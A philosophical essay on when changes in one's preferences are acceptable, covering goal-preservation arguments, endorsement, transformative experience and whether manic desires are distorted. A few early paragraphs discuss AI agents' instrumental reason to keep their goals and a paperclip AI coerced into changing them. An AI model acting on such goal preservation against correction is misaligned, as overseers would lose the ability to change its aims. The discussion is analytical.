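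Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him willing to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and foresees that people will die if he takes it. He would be content with the killing afterwards, but he makes the choice based on his current preferences.

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro gave a general version of this argument in a paper about AI. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future selves pursue the same goal, so almost any fundamental goal gives an agent a reason to keep it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed that the argument holds only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goals.

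The second condition is easy to miss. Let V₀ be the agent's present way of valuing how things are, V₁ its way of valuing them tomorrow, and so on, and let s₀, s₁, s₂ be the states of the world on those days. Gandhi tries to maximise

V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

Another agent might judge each day by whatever it will value on that day, and maximise

V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

The second agent has no reason to keep its goals. If it could, it would immediately exchange them for goals that are very easy to achieve.

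An agent can judge by present preferences without imposing present tastes on the future. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park at ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. If his fundamental preference is to enjoy himself, he can turn the offer down without giving up that preference.

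Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that it is irrational to abandon an aim. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this aim overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and leaves the wall unfinished on the second, when she no longer wants it blue. So there is never a time when she has an aim and fails to pursue it. A critic replies, in an online discussion of the paper, that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

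The critic seems right about Marian if she simply wants the wall to be blue. Some desires do apply only if they last. Someone who looks forward to ice cream after dinner usually wants it only if she will still feel like it then, so she loses nothing if the desire fades. But Gandhi's desire that nobody be killed has no such condition, so he has a reason to protect it.

However, his refusal is not evidence that his aims are good, because a complete egoist would also refuse a pill that made him generous, and for the same reason.

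### What makes a change acceptable

The easiest exception is a change caused by new information. Nadia won't mind losing her preference for Lisbon when she learns that the contract there lasts only a year, because she preferred Lisbon partly for the job security. She can also approve of a process without knowing where it will lead. For example, she might agree to act on whatever preferences she has after spending a month in each city, even if she then cares less about sunshine than she does now.

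People may also welcome a change that removes a conflict. Nadia's circular preferences leave her wishing for a different city whichever one she picks, so she has a reason to want one of those preferences to change. The conflict can also be between people, as in Zinke's example in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and Ben wants to go to the sea, but they can afford only one trip and are determined to go together. Each of them might be glad to acquire the other's taste.

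A second-order desire can also make someone welcome a change. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug but would prefer not to want it, and in 1974, Richard Jeffrey discussed a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. Both would happily take a pill that removed the craving. In a milder case from Pettigrew, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He expects to become more like her if they spend more time together.

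Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested roughly that second-order desires should decide such cases. Pettigrew has two objections. The first is that second-order desires often change along with the desires they are about. Someone who doesn't want children, and is glad not to, may become a parent who wants them and is glad of that too, so the two selves disagree at both levels. The second is that Giang could remove his conflict either by coming to enjoy frivolity or by no longer wishing to enjoy it, and Pettigrew finds no principled reason to favour the second-order desire.

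The remaining exception is when someone else offers a reward for changing. Suppose a rich eccentric offers Nadia a drug that would make her care about collecting stamps instead of teaching. By her present preferences, her future is worth 10 if she keeps her aims and 4 if she changes them, since she would teach fewer children and teach them badly, so she refuses. He then promises to build a school if she takes the drug. The school is worth 7 by her present preferences, so changing is now worth 4 + 7 = 11, and she accepts.

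Stamp collecting is no more worthwhile than it was before he mentioned the school, and he could have used the same bribe to make her want to count blades of grass. Her endorsement depends on everything that comes with the change, so it doesn't show that the new aims themselves are better.

Threats work the same way. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI that cares only about producing paperclips. A more powerful AI captures it and orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. The first AI would choose whichever answer it expected to lead to more paperclips, so it might agree to change. A reward can also depend on what the new aims are. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an agent may want to become one that always honours its contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with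 it. A dishonest trader could have the same reason to become honest. The change would probably make him a better person, but he would have agreed to it for the sake of business.

### Approval before and after

Successful brainwashing guarantees that its victim will be glad of it, as Carlsmith's man who cares only about paperclips illustrates, so people can't justify a choice merely by saying that they will be glad they made it. The same problem affects one test of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. The test is whether the people a nudge steers would approve of it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that if a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change. Pettigrew discusses this objection in an article on nudging.

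Later endorsement can mislead even when nobody has been manipulated. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will love the child she has, and will prefer having had that child to having had any other. She can therefore truthfully say that if she doesn't wait, she will be glad she didn't, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

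In another of his cases, later endorsement cannot settle the choice. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years, and it would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards so far that she would wish she had never bothered. But if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had written it.

Requiring prior endorsement would rule out what the brainwasher did, provided nobody bribed the victim. But it would also rule out changes that seem good. Imagine a landlord who doesn't care about his tenants. He knows their flats are damp and their children are often ill. He would refuse a pill that made him care, because he would then spend money on repairs. One winter his own house floods, he moves into one of the flats, and by spring he cares about the tenants. Most people would say he has improved. One could reply that he would have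 approved beforehand with better information, but he already knew about the damp and the illness.

Falling in love is similar. A woman devoted to her career might be horrified by a drug that would make her value a particular stranger's happiness as much as her own. If she meets the stranger and the same change happens because she falls in love, neither she nor her friends will usually think something has gone wrong.

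Pettigrew thinks such choices are hard because two considerations conflict. People want to get what they now value, and someone who would do anything to acquire values that are easier to satisfy hardly seems to value anything. But people also need some way to escape their present values, or they become parochial.

Requiring an agent to approve of a change in their preferences both before and after it happens doesn't solve the problem. Nadia's change passes both tests, because she accepts the drug because of the school and will be pleased with her decision once she loves stamps. The landlord's change of heart fails the first test, because the landlord didn't approve of it beforehand.

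### A chain of steps

Preferences usually change gradually, and a person may approve of every step towards something she would have rejected at the start. Suppose Tomas, a doctor, spends 15 hours a week at a free clinic. Each year a private hospital offers him a bonus to give up some of these hours, and each year of dealing with the hospital makes him care a little less about the clinic. Every bonus is worth 10 to him.

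| Year | Weekly hours he gives up | Value of an hour to him that year | Loss by that year's preferences | Loss by first-year preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| All five | 15 | | | 75 |

Each loss is less than 10 by the preferences he has at the time, so he accepts every offer. After five years he has left the clinic altogether. By the preferences he started with, he has lost 75 and gained only 50, so he would have refused if the hospital had offered all five steps at once.

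If Tomas could see the offers coming, he could reason backward, as Nadia did with the agent who traded contracts. Assume the hospital will stop making offers once he refuses one. In the fourth and fifth years he would accept, even looking ahead. In the third year he would see that accepting leads to the loss of all 12 remaining hours. At 3 points an hour, he would lose 36 points in exchange for bonuses worth 30, so he would refuse. Knowing this, he can safely accept the first two offers, which leaves him 5 points better off by his original preferences. No other stopping point would leave him better off by those preferences. Foresight is enough to protect him with these figures, but people rarely know which offers are coming or how much each will change them.

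Tomas could also commit himself at the start. Pettigrew's Fernando has the chance to do this. He thinks it important to give to effective charities, but he expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. His pension scheme will let him promise a tenth of his pension to charity, and he can't later withdraw. (Self-binding directives give a similar power to people who expect to become ill.)

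It isn't obvious that the earlier self should have this power. Wanting to provide for one's children is not a corruption, and Fernando at seventy may know more about them than he does now. Chains of changes can also end in better preferences. A man who grew up with a strong prejudice might lose a little of it every year through friendships he is glad of at the time. At eighteen he would have been disgusted by the person he is at forty. If his younger self's disgust doesn't count against that change, then Tomas's verdict in the first year can't be enough to condemn the change in Tomas.

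### Pills that replace what a person cares about

Gandhi's pill would harm other people, but in 2006 Richard Arneson described one that mainly affects the person who takes it. He imagined being married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only simple things, such as mindless work and television, which he could easily have. Over his whole life he would be better satisfied than if he had not taken it.

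In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules changes the example so that the pill gives Arneson a passion for reading about science, which makes it harder to object that his new desires are worthless. St. Jules also stipulates that Arneson would have a very happy life without the pill, and that he has no false beliefs in either case. If welfare is just the total satisfaction of desires over a lifetime, the pill is good for him.

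John Rawls complained in 1982 that theories of this kind treat people as "bare persons", who would abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever they expected greater satisfaction from doing so. It is hard to see how someone like that could cherish Sam. St. Jules accepts that Arneson might be a bare person, in which case he can take the pill. But if Arneson would rather not take it, St. Jules thinks taking it would be worse for him, however satisfied it made him.

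A theory can explain this if it gives weight to satisfying preferences but doesn't count it as good to create satisfied ones. St. Jules calls such views preference-affecting, and cites Brian Barry, Krister Bykvist and others for the idea. Suppose Arneson's present desires would be satisfied to a level of 80 without the pill but only 20 with it, and that the pill would create new desires satisfied to a level of 90. Adding everything up favours taking the pill, since 20 plus 90 is 110, which is more than 80. A preference-affecting view leaves out the 90 and so favours refusing, by 80 to 20.

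One objection is that people are often wrong about what is good for them, and that Arneson is ignoring how he would feel after taking the pill. Ignoring those feelings would be a mistake if he were going to have them anyway, as it is for someone who doesn't save for old age. But if Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the new desires, so he isn't neglecting anything he will ever want.

Another response is that we can't compare lives with such different desires. St. Jules answers that, if so, the pill would not be bad for Arneson, and we would have no reason, for his sake, to stop someone from forcing it on him. Others would say that forcing it on him is wrong even if he benefits. That may be true, but it implies that we are protecting him from something good for him.

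Preference-affecting views make it harder to explain how ordinary upbringing benefits a child. Parents who take a child to music lessons hope to create a desire that she will enjoy satisfying for the rest of her life. If creating satisfied desires is never good in itself, the lessons benefit her only through desires she would have had anyway, perhaps a general wish to enjoy herself. But if that wish can justify music lessons, Arneson's general wish to enjoy himself also counts in favour of the pill, and defenders of these views have to explain why that wish doesn't outweigh his love for Sam.

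The simplest version also ignores new desires that go unsatisfied. On that version, a pill that took away Arneson's love of philosophy would be no worse for him if it also gave him a hopeless longing. A defender could count the frustration of new desires as bad without counting their satisfaction as good, but would have to justify treating the two differently. Applied to whole lives, the same reasoning implies that creating happy people is not good in itself. St. Jules accepts this implication, but many philosophers do not.

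Refusing ever to change people's desires would be too strict. Zinke imagines a teenager who is desperate to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could fix. Her parents might reasonably try to interest her in painting or sport. On a preference-affecting view, her future pleasure in painting gives them no reason to encourage the new interest, although they may still want to spare her years of disappointment.

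At the other extreme, Zinke describes a machine that deletes every unsatisfied desire and replaces it with a strong desire for whatever happens to be the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the machine makes people want it to have died on a Tuesday. People may have second-order desires to be left alone, but the machine can avoid frustrating these by removing them first. To distinguish the two cases, Zinke considers the rule that we should try to satisfy people's present desires and change them only if that is impossible. The rule gives plausible results, but Zinke doubts that someone who thinks satisfaction is all that matters could justify it without also appealing to something like autonomy.

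St. Jules mentions a compromise that gives some weight to new desires. If they count for half, Arneson's pill scores 20 + 45 = 65, which is still less than 80, and taking it would be better for him only if the new desires were satisfied to a level above 120. This compromise allows for the music lessons and the painting. St. Jules rejects it because, if the gain were large enough, it would still impose the pill's desires on someone who doesn't want them. That seems a serious drawback in the case of Arneson, who has no unsatisfiable dream and already loves his life.

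### Choosing a life one can't yet imagine

Arneson at least knows what the pill will do. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices people must make without this knowledge. She calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and also changes her deepest preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child.

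Paul argues that this causes trouble for expected utility theory. To decide whether to have a child, a woman needs to know how much she would value being a parent. She would normally find out by imagining it, but Paul thinks nobody can imagine parenthood accurately without having been a parent. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become. But discovery is only one of the things at stake, and someone curious about parenthood might still care more about whether she would be miserable.

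Pettigrew treats the prospective parent's future utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose that, among parents who used to be much like her, half rate parenthood at 9 and half at 1. She can give it an expected utility of 5 and compare that with her utility for remaining childless. Paul replies that she can't learn from statistics how she in particular would find parenthood, and that a choice made this way isn't authentic because she can't grasp what she is choosing. Both points seem fair, but rough evidence is better than none, and she can use it without pretending to know what being a parent feels like.

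Even a perfect forecast would not settle which preferences she should use. Pettigrew has struggled for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He now values time with his friends more than he would value time with a child, but he has watched other people's priorities reverse when they became parents.

The problem would be easier to solve if such changes were discoveries about what is really worthwhile, as new parents suggest when they say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. A person could then treat her future values as she treats future evidence. Someone who thinks tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to put the chance of rain at 60 or 70 per cent should put it at 65 per cent today. In Pettigrew's example, Effie is deciding whether to join the army. She expects that by thirty she will value civilian life at 5 and an army career at either 9 or 1,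 with equal probability. On this view, she should now value both at 5 and be indifferent. But this solution works only if there is one correct set of values, which Pettigrew finds implausible. It also would not make sense to defer to values that a brainwasher was about to instil.

### Averaging over selves

In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew describes himself as a corporate entity made up of past, present and future selves with different values. He makes decisions on behalf of all of them by taking a weighted average of their utilities.

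His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and police work would leave her little room for the latter. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, so she expects to like police work once she is used to it. Pettigrew gives these figures:

| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
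| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, in that job | 10 | 5 |

Suppose she ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of α, and gives her future self the rest. Police work then scores

3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α,

and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights the scores are 6.5 and 5.

The answer depends on the utility scale. If Aneri would later value police work at 6 instead of 10, α would have to be below 1/3. But utilities can't ordinarily be compared between people, and comparing her present utilities with those of a self who has different values raises the same difficulty.

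Philosophers also disagree about the weights. Yoaav Isaacs argues that Aneri should use only her present utilities, which amounts to setting α at 1. If she cares about being happy in ten years' time, her present utilities should already reflect this, and giving her future self a separate weight counts it twice. This objection is strong when people care about their future selves, but less convincing when they don't. A young man might despise the comfort he will want at sixty and refuse to save for it. On Isaacs's view, we can't criticise him unless his refusal conflicts with his present preferences.

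Pettigrew imposes few strict rules on the weights but suggests some reasons for setting them. A past self may deserve some weight if the present self benefits from its sacrifices. A future self may deserve more weight if it shares more memories and beliefs with the present self, or if its values are closer to the present self's. The last suggestion would stop people from serving a future self whose values they hate. But it counts present values twice, in the average and in setting the weights. It would also give very little weight to the man the landlord could become, because that man cares about the tenants.

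Without some limit of this kind, the average ranks taking Arneson's pill above refusing it. Suppose someone values his ordinary life at 8, and would still do so if he refused the pill. He now values life on the pill at 1, but would value it at 100 after taking it. Even if his future self gets a weight of only a tenth, the pill scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, while refusing scores 8. One could rescale each self's utilities to run from 0 to 1, so that no self gains influence by wanting things more intensely. But then a self who barely cares which option is chosen would count for as much as one who cares a great deal.

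To reject the pill without rescaling, Arneson would have to give the self it creates a weight of about 7 per cent or less, but the landlord would have to give his future self a large weight to get the damp repaired. Both future selves have values far from the present ones, and both would be glad of the change. So if the landlord's future self deserves more weight than Arneson's, the reason must be something about the change other than the new self's approval, such as how the change came about or what the new self cares about.

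## Are desires formed in mania distorted, and what shows it?

The landlord and Arneson would both be glad of their new values once they had them, and people in a manic episode usually like theirs too. Suppose Nadia was at the start of such an episode the week she slept three hours a night and wanted to put her savings into a restaurant. Her brother thinks the illness has distorted what she wants, but she thinks she is seeing clearly for the first time. To show that he is right, he needs more than his own disapproval of the restaurant.

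### What mania does to beliefs and desires

Mania is a period of unusually elevated, expansive or irritable mood. It occurs mainly in bipolar disorder, an illness in which most people also have periods of depression. In the clinical descriptions collected in *Bipolar Disorder and Competence*, manic people often feel invulnerable and have an inflated opinion of themselves. They weigh risks and benefits differently from usual, and may spend lavishly, start unwise businesses or have sexual encounters that they later regret. They are also easily distracted and worse at planning. In bipolar I disorder, the form with full mania, the median mood episode lasts 13 weeks.

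Mania could make Nadia want the restaurant by changing what she believes or by changing what she cares about. Suppose when she is well, keeping her savings has a utility of 10, a successful restaurant 20 and a failed one 0. She knows the restaurant has a 10 per cent chance of success, so the venture is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 to her. If mania made her think the chance was 90 per cent, the venture would be worth 18 to her, although her fundamental preferences would be the same. Or she might still accept the 10 per cent figure but care far more about success and far less about security.

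Manic people have some false beliefs. Martin, Gergel and Owen (2018), in *Manic temporality*, interviewed 12 people in hospital with acute mania. All of them could describe earlier episodes, and many knew the warning signs. One had been having episodes for 35 years and reported always being able to tell when another was coming. Yet all 12 denied being manic at the time, and almost all denied they would ever be manic again. They expected a wonderful future but said very little about what would be in it.

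It is less clear that these beliefs come first. The Swiss psychiatrist Ludwig Binswanger distinguished optimism that rests on a belief from optimism that is simply a mood. Odysseus expects to get home because he believes Athena will protect him, so he would lose hope if he stopped believing that. Binswanger thought manic optimism had no such basis. He lent one patient Goethe's *Faust*, and she told him it was lucky that Goethe had lived before her, since otherwise she would have had to write it. If he was right, Nadia's brother could correct her estimate of the restaurant's chances and find that she was just as confident about something else.

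Laboratory studies don't settle whether mania distorts desires. People with bipolar disorder tend to do badly at a gambling task in which players learn which decks of cards are worth choosing. *Altered Risk-Taking Behavior in Early-Stage Bipolar Disorder With a History of Psychosis* suggests that this may be mostly because they have trouble estimating what each deck is worth, and cites a meta-analysis of six studies using other tasks that found no overall increase in risk-taking. But *Risk for bipolar spectrum disorders associated with positive urgency* describes a leading model on which people with the disorder are unusually sensitive to rewards and pursue them excessively when manic, which looks more like a change in desire. *Better Than I Thought* points out that manic patients are usually medicated and often hospitalised, which makes it hard to study mania by itself.

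Informed-desire theories are about what a person would want if they knew the facts, so they can discount a manic desire that depends on a false belief. A manic person who knows the facts and still wants the restaurant is a harder case for them.

### A manic ranking can be coherent

Suppose Nadia has the same beliefs in both moods, including the belief that the restaurant has a 10 per cent chance of success. Her utilities are as follows:

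| | Well | Manic |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping her savings | 10 | 2 |
| The restaurant succeeds | 20 | 100 |
| The restaurant fails | 0 | 0 |
| Investing, with a 10 per cent chance of success | 2 | 10 |

In one example, a woman assigns a utility of 10 to keeping her savings and 2 to investing them when she is well, and the reverse when she is manic. She ranks her options by expected utility in both states, so both sets of preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.

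The two columns represent different preferences, not just different scales. When she is well, keeping her savings is halfway between failure and success, so she would invest only if the chance of success were above 50 per cent, whereas when she is manic she would invest at any chance above 2 per cent. The axioms allow both attitudes. Heathwood's proposal to count only desires for things that genuinely appeal to a person doesn't exclude the manic desire either, because the restaurant appeals to her more than anything ever has.

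A depressed person's preferences can also be coherent. Some philosophers object to desire theories of welfare on the grounds that a severely depressed person may have no desires at all and still be badly off. Yu (2025) tries to answer this objection in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*. If such a person were indifferent between all outcomes, their preferences would satisfy every axiom.

Suppose Nadia's moods alternate, and a trader charges her £500 each time she moves her savings into or out of the restaurant, a fee she is willing to pay in either mood. She moves them in when she is manic and out when she is well. After one cycle she has her savings back, less £1,000 that she would rather have in both moods, and the trader can repeat this with each new episode.

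Her loss reveals a conflict in her preferences over time, but it doesn't show which mood is mistaken. She could stop losing money by staying well, or just as effectively by taking a drug that kept her manic for life. Her brother can't appeal to coherence at one time or over time, so he has to find something else wrong with the desire.

### False beliefs and narrowed attention

Someone might say that desires formed in mania are distorted because the manic person is wrong about the facts. Depressed people can also be wrong, in the opposite direction. *Misevaluating the Future* (Owen, Martin and Gergel, 2018) quotes a severely depressed patient who agreed that treatment must have worked before but was sure it could not work again. Testing for false beliefs also sensibly leaves out grief, since a widow who has lost interest in going out is not wrong about her husband's death. But an infatuated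 man may be wrong about nearly everything to do with the woman he admires, and his friends would usually call him foolish rather than ill. The test is also hard to apply to a religious conversion, because the convert and her old friends disagree about whether her new beliefs are false.

This objection doesn't apply to Nadia as the table describes her, because she knows the odds. Her brother could instead object that she isn't thinking about everything that matters. *Cognitive Processes and Legal Capacity in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* reports problems with attention and working memory in both manic and depressive episodes, and warns that someone in an episode may miss important information in a contract. Nadia may not have thought for days about the flat she was saving to buy. If her brother mentions the flat and her desire for the restaurant fades, narrowed attention probably caused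 that desire.

However, people who are bereaved, infatuated or newly religious may also think about only one thing for weeks. We wouldn't say that a widow's wish to keep her husband's letters is distorted because she thinks of nothing else. Narrow attention is a problem when it leaves out something the person cares about, but Nadia may reply that she remembers the flat and no longer wants it. Harsanyi would exclude her desire on the grounds that she is not in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice, but her brother would still have to show that she isn't.

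### A desire that would attach to anything

Owen and his colleagues offer a better account of what goes wrong. They found that people with severe depression or mania expected a uniformly bad or uniformly good future. When everything ahead looks equally bad or equally good, they can't properly compare what would follow from different choices. They also stop learning from the past, because no earlier recovery or disaster seems relevant to what will happen next. Six people with milder depression also found the future bleak, but they could still imagine treatment making it better.

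Nadia's brother could test for this by asking about other ventures. Suppose she would be just as keen to start a film studio or a shipping line, and every idea he suggests is worth 100 to her. Then nothing about restaurants explains why she wants one. Her preferences could still be coherent, but her desire is distorted in the sense that it no longer depends on what the venture is like, although she may believe it does and talk at length about the menu. He can point this out without claiming that security is better than adventure.

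The test works less well when applied to one desire at a time. A mother may love her son whatever she learns about his character and still be able to tell a good school from a bad one. A convert may keep her faith whatever anyone says to her and still decide sensibly whether to sell her house. An infatuated man may have poor judgment about one woman but good judgment about his job. In severe mania and severe depression, the insensitivity to evidence and argument extends to almost everything.

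Grief is an intermediate case. A widow may feel at first that nothing will ever be good again, but if she enjoys an afternoon with friends, she may start to think she could enjoy another. In 1923 the psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski described a depressed man he had lived with for two months, who insisted every day that he would be executed that night. Surviving each night did not change what he expected the next day.

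*Bipolar Disorder and Competence* objects that autonomy can't depend on responding to reasons, because people do many things for no reason, such as daydreaming or stroking a dog. It also mentions Bertrand Russell, who suddenly realised on a bicycle ride that he no longer loved his wife. But a desire can arise without a reason and still respond to reasons afterwards. For example, someone absent-mindedly stroking a dog will stop if it growls.

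The evidence that mania has this effect comes from a small number of people, all ill enough to be in hospital, who were selected and interviewed by the same psychiatrist. An experiment in *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* offers some support. Volunteers at low risk of bipolar disorder became more cautious after a win. Those who seemed to be at high risk did so less, and patients with the disorder least of all. This suggests that recent results have less influence on the patients' choices, though the patients were not necessarily manic.

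Some manic desires would also pass the test. If Nadia laughed at the shipping line and could explain what she liked about running a restaurant, her brother would have much less reason to call her desire distorted, even if she had slept three hours a night all week.

### Short episodes, regret and old aims

The brother may feel that the main problem is that Nadia's desires are temporary. In three months she will probably want her savings back. *Bipolar Disorder and Competence* answers this with the case of a conservative Christian who loses his faith when a friend dies, sleeps with several people, and regains his faith a few weeks later. It would be very odd to say that he had not validly consented, even if his partners knew his loss of faith might not last. The paper then supposes that he loses and regains his faith every few years, as someone with bipolar disorder might have repeated episodes,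 and argues that the repetition makes no difference.

The same paper describes a thrifty man who goes out for a $30 meal and impulsively orders a $500 steak. In one version, he regrets it when the bill comes. In another, he decides that he has been too careful with money and spends freely for years. His decision to order the steak is the same in both versions, so what he later wants can't determine whether he was competent to make it.

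These are good arguments about consent, but Nadia's brother is asking whether her desire is a good guide to what is good for her. Someone can be competent to make a decision even when her desire is a poor guide, just as a waiter may be entitled to charge for a steak that the customer had no good reason to buy.

How long a desire lasts is a poor test of whether it is distorted. Nadia's desires would be no less distorted if her mania lasted 40 years instead of 13 weeks. Severe depression can last longer than an infatuation, and grief can last longer than either. The effects of conversion and brainwashing may both be permanent.

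Regret is no more reliable than later endorsement, because the person who feels it may also have been changed. A man who leaves his wife for someone he is infatuated with may regret it only because the new relationship fails. A convert may regret her whole earlier life. In bipolar disorder, mania may also give way to depression, in which a person is likely to regret good decisions along with bad ones. Regret is better evidence when the person has recovered from both. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* reports that psychiatric patients who regained the capacity to decide about treatment later approved of what doctors had decided for them. But they were judging by the preferences they had when well, so their approval doesn't settle whether those preferences should count for more than the ones they had when ill.

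The remaining ground for calling manic desires distorted is that they conflict with aims the person has had for years, but this conflict isn't enough on its own. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think a competent person must have values that are at least minimally stable. Nadia has been saving for a flat since she was 25, and a manic episode seems a bad reason to abandon that plan. But conversions also overturn long-held aims, as did the landlord's improvement, and a widow may have to give up plans that she and her husband made together. If conflict with old aims were enough to make a desire distorted, nobody's desires could improve very much.

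It may also be unclear which aims are the old ones. *Mild mania and well-being* (1994) describes Mr M., who sometimes accepted medication and sometimes refused it, and whose aims in life were radically different on and off it. If his good consisted in satisfying his desires, an endless cycle of treatment and no treatment seemed best for him. If it consisted in pleasure, he was better off mildly manic. A list of things that are good for everyone could have settled the matter, but it would have risked imposing other people's values on him.

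### What people with bipolar disorder want done

People who have been both manic and well can compare the two states, and some of them want to be treated when they are ill even if they refuse at the time. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, is an advance instruction to override such a refusal. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the person can't revoke it during the kind of crisis it was written for. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives, but most countries' laws don't.

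In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a survey to 20,134 people on its mailing list, asking whether it was a good idea for someone's care plan to apply even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 719 (77 per cent) said definitely or probably yes, 90 (10 per cent) said no, and 120 (13 per cent) were undecided (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*).

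The survey then asked why, and 565 people gave answers clear enough to analyse:

| View of self-binding directives | People | Most common reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (411 people) |
| Undecided | 37 (7%) | Practical problems with writing or using a directive (36 people) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical problems with writing or using a directive (33 people) |

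The share in favour is higher here than among all 932, partly because undecided people were much less likely to give a reason.

Those in favour of a directive mostly described a definite change in how they thought, rather than a higher risk of harm. Some said they became a different person, or wanted to die when depressed and were grateful afterwards to be alive. A smaller group of 36 said a directive would give them more control or better express who they were. One already had a similar arrangement and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Hospitals had detained 193 of the respondents against their will, and 165 of these people, who knew what detention was like, were in favour.

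Of the 65 people against a directive, 26 said their thinking was still valid when they were ill, and 26 said a directive would violate their rights or disrespect them. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Others worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. A few thought a directive might stop doctors from giving better treatment.

The response rate was only 5.6 per cent, counting carers, and people already interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. Most respondents were well-educated white British women. The question also began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. So the survey shows that many people with bipolar disorder want self-binding directives, but not that 77 per cent do.

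The survey's respondents and the 12 people in the hospital interviews had all been in both states, but the respondents were better at taking account of both. They were presumably well when they answered, and they remembered their episodes and expected to have more. The hospital patients thought they were fine. They remembered earlier episodes and knew how badly those had ended, but could not apply this to their present or future. This difference is a reason to give more weight to what people want when they are well, and it doesn't rely on the fact that most people are well most of the time.

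This reason is weaker if an episode leaves someone able to decide. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only once they could no longer decide. *Bipolar Disorder and Competence* also favours Ulysses contracts, but argues that many manic people are competent. Enforcing a contract against them would override a competent person's decision, which is much harder to justify. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 articles on the reasons for and against such directives. A summary from King's College London, *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives*, calls for trials in which someone assesses the person's capacity and an independent reviewer checks the decision.

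### Elevated states as one's own

Some people value their manic states. One survey respondent who rejected directives said that mania made them happy and productive, and helped them move their life forward in ways that would be impossible in hospital. They thought depression had done far more damage than mania, but expected psychiatrists to press them to accept treatment for both.

Porter defends a similar view in *Mania, urgency, and the structure of agency*. He argues that mania makes everything seem urgent, which changes how a person responds to her reasons and can make her less reliable, but does not destroy the basic abilities autonomy requires. He thinks manic people's autonomy is threatened less by mania than by others who fail to recognise that manic people are still acting for reasons. If he is right, Nadia might be rushing into the restaurant without having lost the ability to judge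 it.

Research on patients' capacity to decide gives this view some support. In one study of 36 manic patients in hospital, 97 per cent lacked the capacity to make decisions about treatment, as did 22 of 23 in another. But a third study, which used a different interview, found that 19 of 50 had it. Manic people who never go to hospital are probably less impaired on average, so a diagnosis of mania is not enough to show that someone lacks this capacity.

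Outsiders have also called desires sick because they disliked them. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright called enslaved people's desire to run away a mental illness, and in the twentieth century Soviet psychiatrists locked up political dissidents. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities now opposes both involuntary treatment and assessments of mental capacity, partly because it thinks these assessments depend on social and political circumstances. Gergel and colleagues reply that a ban on involuntary treatment would also prevent people from arranging it for themselves.

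English law tries to prevent this kind of abuse by stating that an unwise decision does not in itself show that someone is unable to decide. Asking whether the person would have wanted almost anything else just as much also offers some protection. People who fled slavery wanted freedom because of what slavery was like, and would not have been as eager to run to another plantation, so this test would not have supported Cartwright's diagnosis. But a psychiatrist who applied it carelessly could still assume that a patient had no reason for a desire because the reason was unfamiliar.

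### Choosing to be manic

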